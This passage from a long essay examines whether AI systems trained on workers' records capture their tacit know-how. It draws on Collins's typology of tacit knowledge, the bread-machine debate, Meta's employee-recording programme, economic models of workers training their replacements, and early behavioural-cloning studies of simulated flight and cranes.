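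The curse comes from the last term, $\beta T_{nm}$. The capture rate, $\beta$, is how efficiently a company's systems record the experts' judgements and turn them into training data. If experts spend 1,000 hours on such work and $\beta$ is 0.2, the term adds 200 units of knowledge. If better logging raises $\beta$ to 0.4, the same 1,000 hours add 400 units.

Catalini and colleagues think experts who are asked to supply corrections face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. They could protect themselves as a group by refusing, but each one does better by taking the fee, because if she refuses, someone with similar experience will accept. This assumes that experts cannot act together. British machinists did act together when they bargained over record-playback through their unions, although that is harder when a company can hire experts anywhere in the world.

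The extraction term is an assumption rather than an estimate. With a constant $\beta$, the thousandth correction of a familiar mistake adds as much as the first, which seems unlikely. The model has a separate equation for human experience, which grows with study and practice and fades over time. Recording an expert's judgement does not reduce that experience. She directly loses her scarcity and the higher fee that came with it. Catalini and colleagues do expect skill itself to decline, but because automation removes the routine work from which juniors learn.

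### New know-how around the machine

Critics accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, but according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), he had already answered this charge in his introduction. Qin and Cheon report a more damaging criticism, that he treated workers as passive. Andrew Friedman, for example, argued that managers often leave workers some freedom because they need them to adapt when conditions change. Automation can also make a job more skilled, as it did for the operators in Zuboff's study who learned to reason about the whole mill. Numerical control also created skilled programming jobs, although the machinists who lost discretion did not necessarily get them.

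Piore objects to treating know-how as a fixed stock that can be taken away. He watched factory workers take over new equipment from engineers. The jobs became less skilled as measured by formal education, but the workers' own understanding of the machines was new knowledge. Such learning can continue for years. At the Swedish ironworks of Horndal, productivity rose by about 2 per cent a year for fifteen years without new investment, which the economist Kenneth Arrow attributed to learning on the job. Horning likewise expects people to develop new local know-how as they find ways to make AI systems usable.

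The early automated machine tools partly support Piore. Their designers assumed that an unskilled worker could load the metal and leave the tape to run, but materials varied and tools wore down, so somebody still had to watch and adjust. However, people can develop new know-how only if they stay close to the equipment and are allowed to change how they use it. A dismissed worker gets no such chance, and her replacement may have to bargain from the beginning.

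In a 1999 review of *Seeing Like a State*, the economist Paul Seabright accused Scott of telling stories that flatter local knowledge. His counterexample was a vineyard in the Languedoc, in southern France, whose owners had never made wine. In the early 1970s they took the advice of two professors, a specialist in winemaking and a geologist, and a leading French guide compared their 1978 vintage to Château Lafite. The example counts against any claim that textbook methods always fail without local tradition, though one vineyard proves little about agriculture and the professors presumably had practical experience of their own. It is weaker evidence against the argument about power, since growers who lose control of their methods may be worse off even if the wine improves.

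### When the owner cannot read it either

Taylor's managers were supposed to get rules they could read, teach to a new worker and revise when a machine changed. A company that trains a model on its best workers' records gets weights that neither its managers nor its workers can read. It is in much the same position as a factory with a record-playback tape, whose managers could repeat what the machinist did without knowing why he did it.

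In a dispute over pay, it may hardly matter whether anyone understands how a model does the work. A company facing a strike needs the work done, and a reliable model can do it. Workers may even be worse off than they were under Taylor. A machinist could point to the mistake in a bad instruction card, but a nurse who disagrees with a model may have no rule to point to.

The company's position is less secure when the model starts to go wrong, because it needs people who can recognise a bad result and demonstrate a better one, as Ford did when its AI tools fell short. Practitioners who have kept their skill could charge a lot for this help. But every correction they made would also give the company more training data, so their advantage might not last.

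## The case that the know-how is never captured at all

Some philosophers and sociologists reject Taylor and Braverman's shared assumption that a worker's know-how can pass to the employer. In their view, a model trained on a practitioner's records acquires an account of what she did, without the competence that produced it. Similarly, a film of a baker at work shows every movement of her hands, but not what she would have done if the flour had been damp. Unlike a film, a trained model can respond to new situations, so the sceptics have to explain why that ability is not the same competence in another form.

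### The bread-making machine

Their best-known example is a home bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita was developing in the mid-1980s. The prototype burned the crust but left the inside raw. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, trained with the head baker at the Osaka International Hotel. He could not explain how he kneaded, but after practising beside him she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described this to the engineers as a "twisting stretch", and they fitted ribs inside the machine that moved the dough in a similar way.

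Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi told the story in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) to show how a firm turns tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. Tanaka learned the skill by working with the baker, which Gourlay identifies as their main illustration of "socialization". She then put part of it into words, and the engineers built it into the machine and its manual. On this account, anyone who buys the machine gets some of the master baker's know-how.

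In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this claim by making bread with and without the machine and comparing what people had to do in each case. They concluded that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions, and that it works because other people supply the rest.

Collins and Ribeiro call the bread machine a "social prosthesis", meaning a device that can fill a person's place because the people around it make up for what it lacks. A master baker feels how much water the day's flour will take. The machine's owner weighs out the amounts in the manual, which are right only because a mill has produced flour of a predictable kind and somebody at the factory has tested the recipe. The machine then kneads until a timer stops it, whereas the baker would stop when the dough felt ready. If the loaf comes out flat, the owner has to notice,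 suspect the yeast and buy more. The owner also decides whether the family would prefer rolls.

*Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion* (Nonaka and von Krogh, 2009) defends the original theory by placing tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum, so that know-how can become more explicit without becoming fully explicit. That seems right for the baker's twist, since something clearly passed from the baker's hands to the machine's ribs. But the ribs make the same movement whether or not the dough needs it, and they stop on a timer, while part of the baker's skill was knowing when to stop.

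### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist of science Harry Collins has a general theory of why the machine could take over the twist and little else. He and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished two types of action. People try to perform mimeomorphic actions the same way every time, so a machine that repeats the movement has reproduced the action. DevelopSense, a software-testing site, gives their example of a golf swing. Polimorphic actions require different movements in different social settings. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, contrast a salute, which can be copied as a movement, with a greeting, which may come across as a joke or an insult if someone repeats it in the wrong setting.

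In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins also divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why people fail to put it into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could explain but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realise that it matters or that a newcomer lacks it. According to Commoncog, a site about business expertise, all of it can in principle be made explicit, although researchers who study expert decisions often need weeks or months to draw it out. The scientists in Collins's study of laser builders had knowledge of this kind.

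Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Physicists can write down how a bicycle stays upright, but a rider cannot apply the equations fast enough to avoid falling off. Collins imagined cycling where gravity was so weak that the bicycle fell slowly enough for a rider to balance by following written instructions. He concluded that the difficulty comes from human limits, and that a machine without those limits can balance a bicycle.

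Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by living among people who have it. Riding a bicycle through city traffic requires it, because the rider must judge what a driver's glance means, which differs between cities and changes over time. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, explains that Collins regards the individual as a kind of parasite on this shared knowledge. Collins held that only something that can be socialised, or brought up in a group's way of life, can acquire it, and he expected machines to lack this ability for the foreseeable future.

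Collins's theory allows that models can capture some know-how. Catching a swinging crane load is mostly somatic, so he would expect a machine to manage it, as the best clones did. At DK, patient interviewers could probably elicit much of Song's relational knowledge. A nurse deciding whom to see first is a harder case, because she may have to know that one patient complains about everything and another plays down even serious symptoms.

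### Dreyfus and Suchman

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticized artificial intelligence on other grounds since the 1960s. He argued that beginners follow rules but experts do not, even unconsciously. A learner driver may change gear at a set speed, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting any rule. With his brother Stuart, Dreyfus described an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him about once a second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that he did not need to reason consciously about each move, but it does not rule out unconscious calculation.

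Dreyfus also became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, explains why the prediction looked reasonable. Programs searched a tree of possible moves and replies, and the tree grew so quickly that no conceivable computer could follow it to the end of the game. But searching only a little further ahead and estimating the strength of the resulting positions turned out to be enough to beat anyone. Collins thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he appears, since the machine did not play as a human does. This supports Dreyfus's account of human experts but not his forecast about machines, because the computer won without the grandmaster's kind of competence.

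Dreyfus's argument is a strong objection to the expert systems of the 1980s, but a much weaker one to behavioural cloning, which does not require experts to state rules. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother also took neural networks more seriously than rule-based programs, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had something like their bodies, needs and culture.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman's view of plans also bears on what records contain. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that plans help people get into a good position to act, and afterwards help them describe what they did, but do not control the action in detail. In her example, a canoeist studies a set of rapids and plans a route down them, but once in the water responds to each current as it comes and may abandon the plan altogether.

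She reached this view partly by filming people as they struggled with a photocopier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The copier had a help system that used events such as a pressed button or an opened cover to infer what users were trying to do. It could not detect what they said to each other, or when they decided that an instruction must mean something else. Its inferences could therefore differ from the users' own understanding of what was happening for several steps. The logs engineers use to train a model can have the same gaps.

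Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, describe their company's software for learning a professional's methods from observation. They concede that many different accounts of a person's thinking will fit any finite set of observations. For example, a baker who leaves the bread in for longer every Monday may do so because the oven has been cold all weekend, or because Monday's customers like a dark crust. Both explanations fit the log equally well, but only the first predicts that she might stop if the oven were replaced. Weber and Taneja respond by restricting themselves to professional judgement expressed in text, where they think the possibilities are narrow enough for a model to learn regularities.

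### Doctorow on process knowledge

Cory Doctorow makes a more popular version of the argument in *Process knowledge*, an essay published on his site Pluralistic in April 2026. He uses the term for what workers collectively know that documents can never adequately capture. For example, someone who has worked with a machine for years senses how fast to feed it and has the phone number of the retired colleague who can unjam it. He thinks companies undervalue this knowledge because they cannot buy it, sell it or put it on a balance sheet, as they can with patents and copyrights. He ends by criticising people who think a chatbot trained on what skilled workers "say and write down" could replace those workers.

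His main examples are stories he found on Tumblr. In one, an experienced restaurant dishwasher named Claudio trains a sixteen-year-old. The machine takes two minutes per load, so an eight-hour shift allows 240 loads. If it stands idle for one minute after each load, the total falls to 160, the cooks run out of pans, and the dishwasher goes home at two in the morning instead of midnight. Claudio kept some bulky items in reserve so that a full load was always ready. In the other story, a clinic's receptionist looks at the plans for a new building and sees within seconds that a wall will hide the waiting room from her desk. The chief executive suggests that she use the sign-in sheet, and she has to explain that some patients are too shy to approach a desk.

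These stories support Doctorow's complaint about management better than his claim about capture. Claudio explained his method to a teenager in a few sentences, and the receptionist explained hers as soon as someone asked. In Collins's terms, much of what they knew was relational, so a company could have written it down and a model could have learned it from the text. The receptionist's ability to see what was wrong with a plan without being told what to look for would be harder to replace.

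In research chemistry, too, some know-how goes unrecorded and some is recorded but never published. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that published papers leave out much of what laboratory workers know, such as which reagents vary between suppliers and which procedures need undocumented adjustments. More papers of the same kind would not fill the gap. But they also cite a 2016 study of a model trained on unpublished failed experiments from old laboratory records. Its suggestions for making new compounds worked better than those of experienced chemists.

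### What Collins says about language models

Language models are the hardest case for this view. Collins used to point to programs that could not answer questions requiring common sense. In one standard example, a program is told that a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because it was too big, and must say what was too big. He recalls such a contest in New York where the machines "performed abjectly". Language models now answer these questions routinely, and they also handle jokes, tactful letters and many greetings.

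Collins accepts that language models come nearer to socialisation than any earlier AI, because they learn from how people write. Older programs relied on rules that people had inserted, so they went out of date. He still thinks language models lack the upbringing that a child gets in a family, where a few trusted people consistently call the same thing by the same name. He speculates that children acquire their idea of truth in this way. A language model begins with a mass of conflicting text, and its developers try to correct its values afterwards. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One apparently did not exist, and two were other people's work with altered titles. One referee complained that a later version no longer made this mistake. Collins replied that critics are useful even when developers prove them wrong, and admitted that he was not up to date with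 the technology.

In more recent work with the computer scientist Simon Thorne, Collins puts more emphasis on conversation. He had once sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper in which a physics professor attacked their standard method, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the style seemed typical of a crank. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly through conversation in small groups, which language models cannot join. A model might still reach the same verdict from patterns in the published literature, but they doubt physicists would trust it to recognise a good idea that nobody had yet written about.

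Collins and Thorne tested this account with a variation on the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. Collins and Thorne set the game after an apocalypse, when a goat might be worth more than a car. Someone who wants a goat should stay with the first box. In April 2025 they put the question to 20 language models, and all 20 recommended switching without considering the goat's value. All ten people whose answers they counted raised the possibility that the contestant might want the goat.

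The contrast is striking, but the human sample was small, and Collins and Thorne had discarded four other replies. Two of those were a bare yes and a bare no, which may have come from people who never thought about the goat either. The models are also old. A more serious problem is that Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, once people had discussed it in print or developers had added the answer by hand. They give the same explanation for an earlier improvement in ChatGPT, which in 2023 recommended switching even when the doors were made of glass but no longer did about a year later. If they explain successes this way and still treat failures as evidence that a model lacks understanding, no single result can count against their view.

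Researchers could still test Collins and Thorne's explanation over time by writing new puzzles, keeping them off the internet, fixing the scoring in advance, and giving each new generation of models a fresh batch of equal difficulty. If models improve only by absorbing published answers, their success rate on fresh puzzles should stay flat. A steady rise would be strong evidence against the explanation, although it could also reflect better coverage of similar problems in published text.

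Collins and Thorne do not claim that the barrier is permanent. They can imagine a model learning by listening to physicists talk, as Collins did over 45 years among them, although they think it would first need something like a general training in physics. Researchers could test practical know-how more directly with the bread machine than through conversation, by changing the flour, removing everyone who knows how dough should feel, and seeing how long the bread stays good.

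## The case that captured know-how belongs to the workers who supplied it

A bakery can make money from a machine that copies only part of a baker's skill, so people can argue about who should share that money without first settling whether the machine is competent. In the customer-support study, chats by the best agents helped train a tool that mainly benefited weaker ones. Even if the tool had preserved the best agents' know-how perfectly, people who hold the fourth view would still ask whether those agents had agreed to this use of their chats, whether they could have refused, and what anyone owed them. Farmers ask similar questions about data from their land, and Indigenous peoples about knowledge they hold collectively.

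### Recording people at work

In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasional snapshots of their screens. Paul and Horwitz (2026), citing internal memos, reported for Reuters that the recordings would train AI agents to carry out office tasks on their own. Meta said its models still struggled with tasks such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, and promised not to use the data to assess employees' performance. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, employees could not opt out on a work laptop, although privacy law and worker protections kept the programme out of Europe. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

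By the time Meta made some concessions in June, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme, the Model Capability Initiative. Staff could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. On 22 June, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta was halting the programme because the whole company had been able to see sensitive data. It was still suspended in mid-September, according to Mathur (2026) in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, but it had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings.

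By its own account, Meta wanted to record skills that almost any office worker has, such as using a drop-down menu, rather than scarce expertise. IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* mentions that an employee who analysed the log files concluded that the software also recorded code changes, website visits and copied text. Such records could reveal much more about how an engineer works, but Meta disputed the analysis. The case is more informative about whether workers can refuse to be recorded. Employees won pauses and exemptions by protesting together, but the recording stopped only after the leak.

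Factory workers in India have had less say. IBTimes UK's *'This Is a Dystopian Nightmare'* gathers several investigations of workers who wore head cameras so that robots could learn from the footage. The Guardian looked at six factories and found that the factories received money for the recordings while the workers received nothing extra. At a garment factory in Gurugram, employees said they had never consented, and a manager at the robotics data company involved replied that it had obtained consent "in our own way". But a barber and a garment worker told the BBC they had been paid, and the garment worker said the money mattered to his family. None of these reports shows that a robot has replaced anyone who wore a camera.

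Employers in China have told some workers to write up their tasks for AI agents to follow. Someone has written a tool to thwart Colleague Skill, a project for turning a colleague's know-how into instructions for an agent.

Companies can also sell records their employees made years earlier for other purposes. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* reports that Google proposed to pay $10 million for internal data from Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. The airline's archive held about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. On 8 October more than 120 members of Congress urged both companies to protect the former employees' privacy. Google replied that it did not want personal information and that an independent firm would remove or disguise it.

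Some professionals are paid to train models in their own field. Nolan's *An Existential Threat to Organized Labor's Ability to Help People* discusses a New York Magazine report on Mercor, which hires lawyers, scientists and screenwriters to do this work for AI developers. These workers know what they are selling, but as contractors they have no right to unionise under American law, and they compete with one another for batches of tasks. Workers said Mercor cut the rate for the same tasks, in one example from $30 an hour to $16. The Codifier's Curse would predict roughly this, although a surplus of laid-off applicants could equally push rates down.

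### Why a company may have to pay its trainers more

Economists have begun to study what happens when a company needs a worker's help to automate her job. *Training Your Replacement*, an October working paper by Gans and Landry (2026), starts from a 1984 theory by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz. In that theory, an employer cannot watch workers constantly, so it pays them enough that they would hate to lose the job. Economists use "rent" to mean how much better off a worker is with the job than without it. A worker who shirks saves some effort but risks losing the rent.

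Gans and Landry add an AI system that learns the job from a worker who does it properly, then takes over. The worker can cooperate, shirk, or obstruct. Obstructing means doing the job while keeping the system from learning, for example by dealing with customers on channels nobody records. The system learns nothing from a shirker. Cooperating therefore brings the end of the job closer, while shirking delays it, which weakens the threat of dismissal.

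Suppose, using invented numbers, that effort costs a worker the equivalent of $20,000 a year and that the company takes a year on average to catch a shirker. Each week of shirking saves her about $385 worth of effort and carries a risk of dismissal of about 1 in 52. She will work only if the job is worth at least $20,000 more to her than unemployment, because a 1 in 52 chance of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of about $385.

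Now suppose the company brings in an AI system that needs two years on average to learn from her. In each week of honest work, she has about a 1 in 104 chance of completing the training and losing her job. She avoids that risk by shirking, so a week of shirking raises her overall chance of losing the job by only 1 in 104. To keep her working, the company has to make the job worth $40,000 to her. In general:

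$$R = \frac{c}{s - t}$$

Here $R$ is the smallest rent that keeps her working, $c$ is the yearly cost of her effort, $s$ is the yearly rate at which the company catches shirkers, and $t$ is the yearly rate at which training finishes. Without AI, $t$ is zero and $R$ is $20,000. With $s$ at 1 and $t$ at 0.5, $R$ is $40,000. If she discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, her wage has to rise from $22,000 to $44,000. She is better off with the system than without it, even though she will lose her job to it.

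The formula also shows why a company might choose to train more slowly than it could. If training took only 15 months on average, the rent would rise to $100,000, and beyond some speed the company gives the worker more than it gains. Obstruction can also slow training. A worker who obstructs puts in the same effort as before but keeps her job until somebody notices. If the company would need four years on average to notice, she does better by obstructing than by finishing the training in two. Raising her wage would not help, because it would make the job more worth keeping. A company that pays only wages therefore has to stretch the training out to about four years.

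A payment on completion solves both problems. If the company promises her $20,000 on the day the system is ready, the payment makes up for losing a job worth $20,000, so she has no reason to delay. The threat of dismissal works as well as it did before, her wage can go back to $22,000, and the company can train the system as fast as the technology allows. But she has to believe the promise, and Gans and Landry point out that the company would gain by denying that her cooperation had completed the system. Agreeing in advance on a test of whether the system is ready, and leaving the money with a third party, might help.

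Two of their results are less intuitive. A system that learns slowly can create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because she is also building something valuable for the company. If the system learns quickly, it can eliminate a job without automating it. The company refuses to pay the higher wage and hires nobody, so the system has no one to learn from.

Gans and Landry open with the events at Meta, but their model probably fits the press line at DK better. The model has a single worker, whose effort determines how soon training ends. At Meta, thousands of people could supply recordings, so one person's effort would hardly have changed when training ended. A worker there could not have protected her job by shirking, and the company would not have needed to raise the rent it paid her.

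Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, are less optimistic about pay. In their model, a worker decides how far to train an AI "twin" of herself before the company offers her a contract. Her manager cannot see how hard she works, only whether the result is good or bad, and pays her for good results. Her expected gain, after subtracting the cost of her effort, is:

$$U = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1 - \pi_0}\,c$$

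The chance of a good result is $\pi_1$ when she works hard alongside the twin and $\pi_0$ when the twin works alone, and $c$ is again the cost of her effort. Suppose $c$ is 10, $\pi_1$ is 0.6 and $\pi_0$ is 0.2. Her gain is then 5. If training raises only $\pi_1$, to 0.8, her gain falls to 3.3, because the manager can now judge her effort better from the results. If training raises $\pi_1$ to 0.7 and $\pi_0$ to 0.5, her gain rises to 25, but the manager may decide that the twin is good enough alone. This is most likely when a good result is worth little more than a bad one. A worker who thinks ahead may therefore withhold training that would mainly improve her joint results with the twin. If she considers only how much easier her job has become, she may train the twin so well that she loses the job.

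### Evidence that workers hold back

Some people refuse to hand over data once they know what it is for. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2026) ran an experiment with 971 people from the survey website Prolific. Half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI systems on records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The other half watched a similar video that left out AI training. In the first group, 41 per cent turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25 per cent in the second, according to a summary by Harvard D^3, a research institute at the university.

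This is good evidence that knowing about AI training makes people less willing to share. It is weaker evidence that they were protecting their bargaining power, since some may dislike AI or worry about privacy, and a survey answer is very different from a nurse's judgement. Cullen and colleagues also surveyed full-time American workers, and 91 per cent named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records. Common answers were talking off the record and writing less detailed documents. The survey does not show how many workers actually hold back in these ways.

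Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a more dramatic figure, but the survey behind it counted many things as sabotage, including putting company information into unapproved public AI tools, which gives outside systems more know-how rather than less. Only 30 per cent of the self-described saboteurs, or about one in ten of all workers surveyed, said that fear of losing their job was their main reason.

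Workers can also undercut one another, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Catalini and colleagues describe. In Cullen and colleagues' model, collective bargaining over work data removes this problem and can lead to fuller sharing and a fairer division of the gains. But the workers they surveyed preferred individual ownership, according to iAfrica's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*.

### What the law gives each side

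Employers usually own what their employees produce as part of the job. American copyright law, for instance, treats an employee's report or computer program as the employer's from the start. But employees who leave can generally take their skill and experience with them. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager left a company that sold fresh chickens from vans and set up a rival business in the same area. The English Court of Appeal let him use what he remembered about customers, routes and prices, because it did not amount to a trade secret.

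Courts could draw this line fairly easily while skill existed only in people. When an employee left, the company kept the documents and she took the know-how with her. A company that trains a model on her work can keep a working version of her know-how too. The rule about general skill doesn't help her much here, because it protects her freedom to use the skill elsewhere but doesn't let her stop her old employer from using a copy. Copyright doesn't help much either, because it covers the wording of a report but not the method behind it. She could at least argue that a method remains part of her general skill even after her employer's model has learned it.

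European data protection law gives workers more control over the recording itself. An employer needs a legal basis for processing personal data and has to say what it collects, and workers can ask for copies. Employees' consent often does not count, because they may be afraid to refuse. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under these rules against Scale AI, a data company part-owned by Meta. Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* says they concern Outlier, a platform on which more than 900,000 freelancers produce training data. According to the complaints, up to 19 trackers follow people as they work, and four workers who asked for their data never got an answer. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day and that regulators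 have not established any wrongdoing.

Workers could push back by using such rights in a coordinated way, according to an analysis published by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. But privacy law protects information about a person, and much know-how is still useful without the names. If Google receives only anonymous messages from Spirit, that may satisfy the privacy objection without settling the question of payment.

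### Contracts, wages for data and protected expertise

Hollywood unions dealt with some of these questions by contract. After strikes in 2023, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a rule that studios need a performer's consent to make a digital replica and must pay for using it. The Writers Guild of America won rules that studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given came from AI. The guild's contract left open whether studios may train models on members' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that they may not. Replicas were probably easier to negotiate over because everyone can see whose face is on the screen, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a hospital's model which nurse it learned from to flag a certain kind of cough.

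*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, argues more broadly that data is work and deserves pay, although technology companies treat it as a free by-product of people using their services. It adds that people would need something like unions to bargain with such large buyers. Unlike users of a free website, employees already receive a wage, but that wage normally buys their work for a period rather than a lasting copy of how they do it.

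Acemoglu and colleagues want legal protection for workers' expertise partly because it would affect what companies build. In The Hamilton Project's summary of their argument, leading firms put much of their effort into automating tasks because they expect higher returns from it. If firms had to pay for the expertise they captured, automation would become less attractive relative to tools that make trained people more useful. But that protection could also make it expensive to build the second of their imaginary aircraft tools, which learns from thousands of technicians' cases and helps mechanics.

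### Who taught the worker

Critics of these claims point out that hardly anyone invents their own skill. A nurse learns hers from teachers, older colleagues and patients, often while her employer pays her. If Collins is right that much tacit knowledge belongs to a society, no single nurse can claim to own it. This is a good argument against treating know-how as private property, but it doesn't show that the hospital should own it instead. It may support a claim by the whole profession, including the retired nurses who trained the current ones.

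Employers can also say that they have already paid for the know-how. How strong this reply is depends on what workers knew when they took the job. Someone who joins a company that openly records everything can ask for a higher wage, and in Gans and Landry's model she gets one. Spirit's employees wrote their emails to keep an airline running, and few can have expected Google to want those emails.

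Individual shares are also likely to be small and hard to calculate. If Spirit divided the $10 million equally among its 600 million messages, each message would be worth about 1.7 cents, and someone who had written 20,000 of them would receive about $330. Spirit would also pay as much for a message saying "thanks" as for one explaining how to reroute a grounded plane. Shares could instead depend on how much worse the model gets when it is retrained without a person's records. But if two nurses have the same rare skill, removing either one's records may change nothing, so this method could give neither nurse any credit, even though removing both nurses' records would ruin the model.

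A union can avoid this calculation by negotiating one payment for everybody, or by negotiating the right to refuse, which nobody has to price. Either works best while the company still needs its workers' cooperation, but Spirit's former employees have no more work to withhold.

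## Whether imitating an expert copies the knowledge behind the behaviour

How much a company gains from its workers' records depends on what a model can learn from them. In behavioural cloning, the model learns only from recorded situations and the actions an expert took in them. It may match those actions closely and still lack the knowledge the expert would use to act differently in other circumstances. This gap matters much more if the model meets kinds of situation that the expert did not record. Researchers have studied the problem since the early 1990s, first on flight and crane simulators and more recently on surgical robots.

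### Clones that flew better than their teachers

For *Learning to Fly* (Sammut et al., 1992), researchers recorded three people flying a simulator. Each person followed the same seven-stage plan, from take-off through two turns to landing. From these records, the researchers grew a separate decision tree for each of four controls in each stage, so each autopilot had 28 trees. They built a separate autopilot for each person because people can fly the same plan differently. One pilot may hold a steady height with the throttle, and another by tilting the nose up and down.

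The researchers then pruned the trees, cutting off branches that few examples supported, until the aircraft would no longer fly properly. The smallest trees that still worked flew the aircraft very smoothly, because pruning removes most of the branches that fit only a pilot's slips. If a pilot pulls back on the stick in 19 of 20 similar moments and forgets in the other, a pruned tree pulls back every time. Researchers call this the clean-up effect and have also seen it in pole balancing and crane driving. The clone is more consistent than its teacher, but it still follows the choice the teacher usually made.

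The researchers supplied much of the structure themselves. They divided the flight into stages and wrote code by hand to decide when each stage ended. Within a stage, the trees only matched situations to actions. In the left turn, one tree banked the aircraft and another pulled back on the stick whenever the aircraft was banked. Together they produced a coordinated turn, although neither tree referred to the other or to turning. A pilot who is too low knows she has to climb and can choose how. The clone had no such goal, and according to *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001), it "can fail entirely" in a situation outside its training records.

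The crane studies of Urbančič and Bratko had the same weakness. Direct cloning also worked best on the operators whose skill was easiest to do without, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve a star operator's skill. Some volunteers drove cautiously and kept the load from swinging much. Others accelerated hard, let the load swing and removed the swing at the end with exact timing. Suc and Bratko report that the slow, cautious recordings were by far the most useful for building tree-based clones, which had the most trouble with large swings near the target.

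Cloning worked better on a slower task. Sammut describes a clone of a person who assigned workers to stations in a simulated telephone factory. The clone learned from records of 200 shifts, then ran 25 new shifts with random variations and did at least as well as the person. The scheduler routinely dealt with breakdowns and absences, so the records presumably contained many examples of how to respond to them.

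A clone could fly precisely without being robust. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) described an autopilot for a simulated F-16, built from 72 learned behaviours. It controlled the aircraft more tightly than the pilot it had learned from. But Camacho wrote in 2001 that the clones in the F-16 experiments, like those in the earlier flights, lacked robustness.

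### Readable clones and explicit goals

Besides a working autopilot, these researchers wanted clones that people could read. Bratko hoped that people could remove any bad habits a clone had copied, and learn what an exceptional operator was doing so that they could teach less gifted operators to do the same. Other researchers thought readable clones might help flying schools judge a student's aptitude early.

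Decision trees are readable only while they are small. The trees for landing the aircraft ran to 8,542 lines when written out as a computer program. Bain and Sammut reduced this to 680 by learning two kinds of rule separately. Goal rules set a target, such as how steeply the nose should point at a given height and distance from the runway. Effect rules predict how each stick position will affect the aircraft. The controller looks up its current target and picks the action that should bring the aircraft closest to it. The new method needed recordings of five flights instead of thirty, but its clones did not yet land as well as the older ones.

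Explicit goals help because a clone can use them in situations the pilot never recorded. If the aircraft is 300 feet too low, a clone without goals depends on a similar moment in the records, and a good pilot may have left none. A clone with a target height and a model of how the stick affects climbing can calculate what to do.

Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, combined goals with a simple idea about how people correct errors. Their clone does nothing while the aircraft is close to its target height, climb rate and bank angle. When the aircraft drifts, the clone moves a control a little, waits for the effect, and adjusts again. One of the two researchers flew 90 left turns with randomly chosen targets, and they trained the clone on half of them. It flew all 90 without crashing. On the turns kept out of training, its height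 was off by 34 feet on average, compared with 21 for the human pilot. A version with more flexible trees reduced the clone's average error to 14 feet.

All 90 flights were the same manoeuvre, so they are only a modest test of adaptation. The clones in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (Isaac and Sammut, 2003) went further, flying in turbulence and reusing learned manoeuvres on a route that included new ones. However, some of the knowledge behind this flexibility came from the engineers, who chose which quantities counted as goals. The rules about each control's effect describe the aircraft, and a test programme could have supplied them without an expert pilot.

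### How small mistakes add up

Suppose a clone makes a decision every 15 minutes, or 96 a day. In the situations its teacher recorded, it chooses wrongly once in 1,000 times on average. If its mistakes didn't affect later decisions, it would make an average of about 0.1 wrong decisions a day (96 × 0.001), which amounts to roughly a minute and a half of doing the wrong thing.

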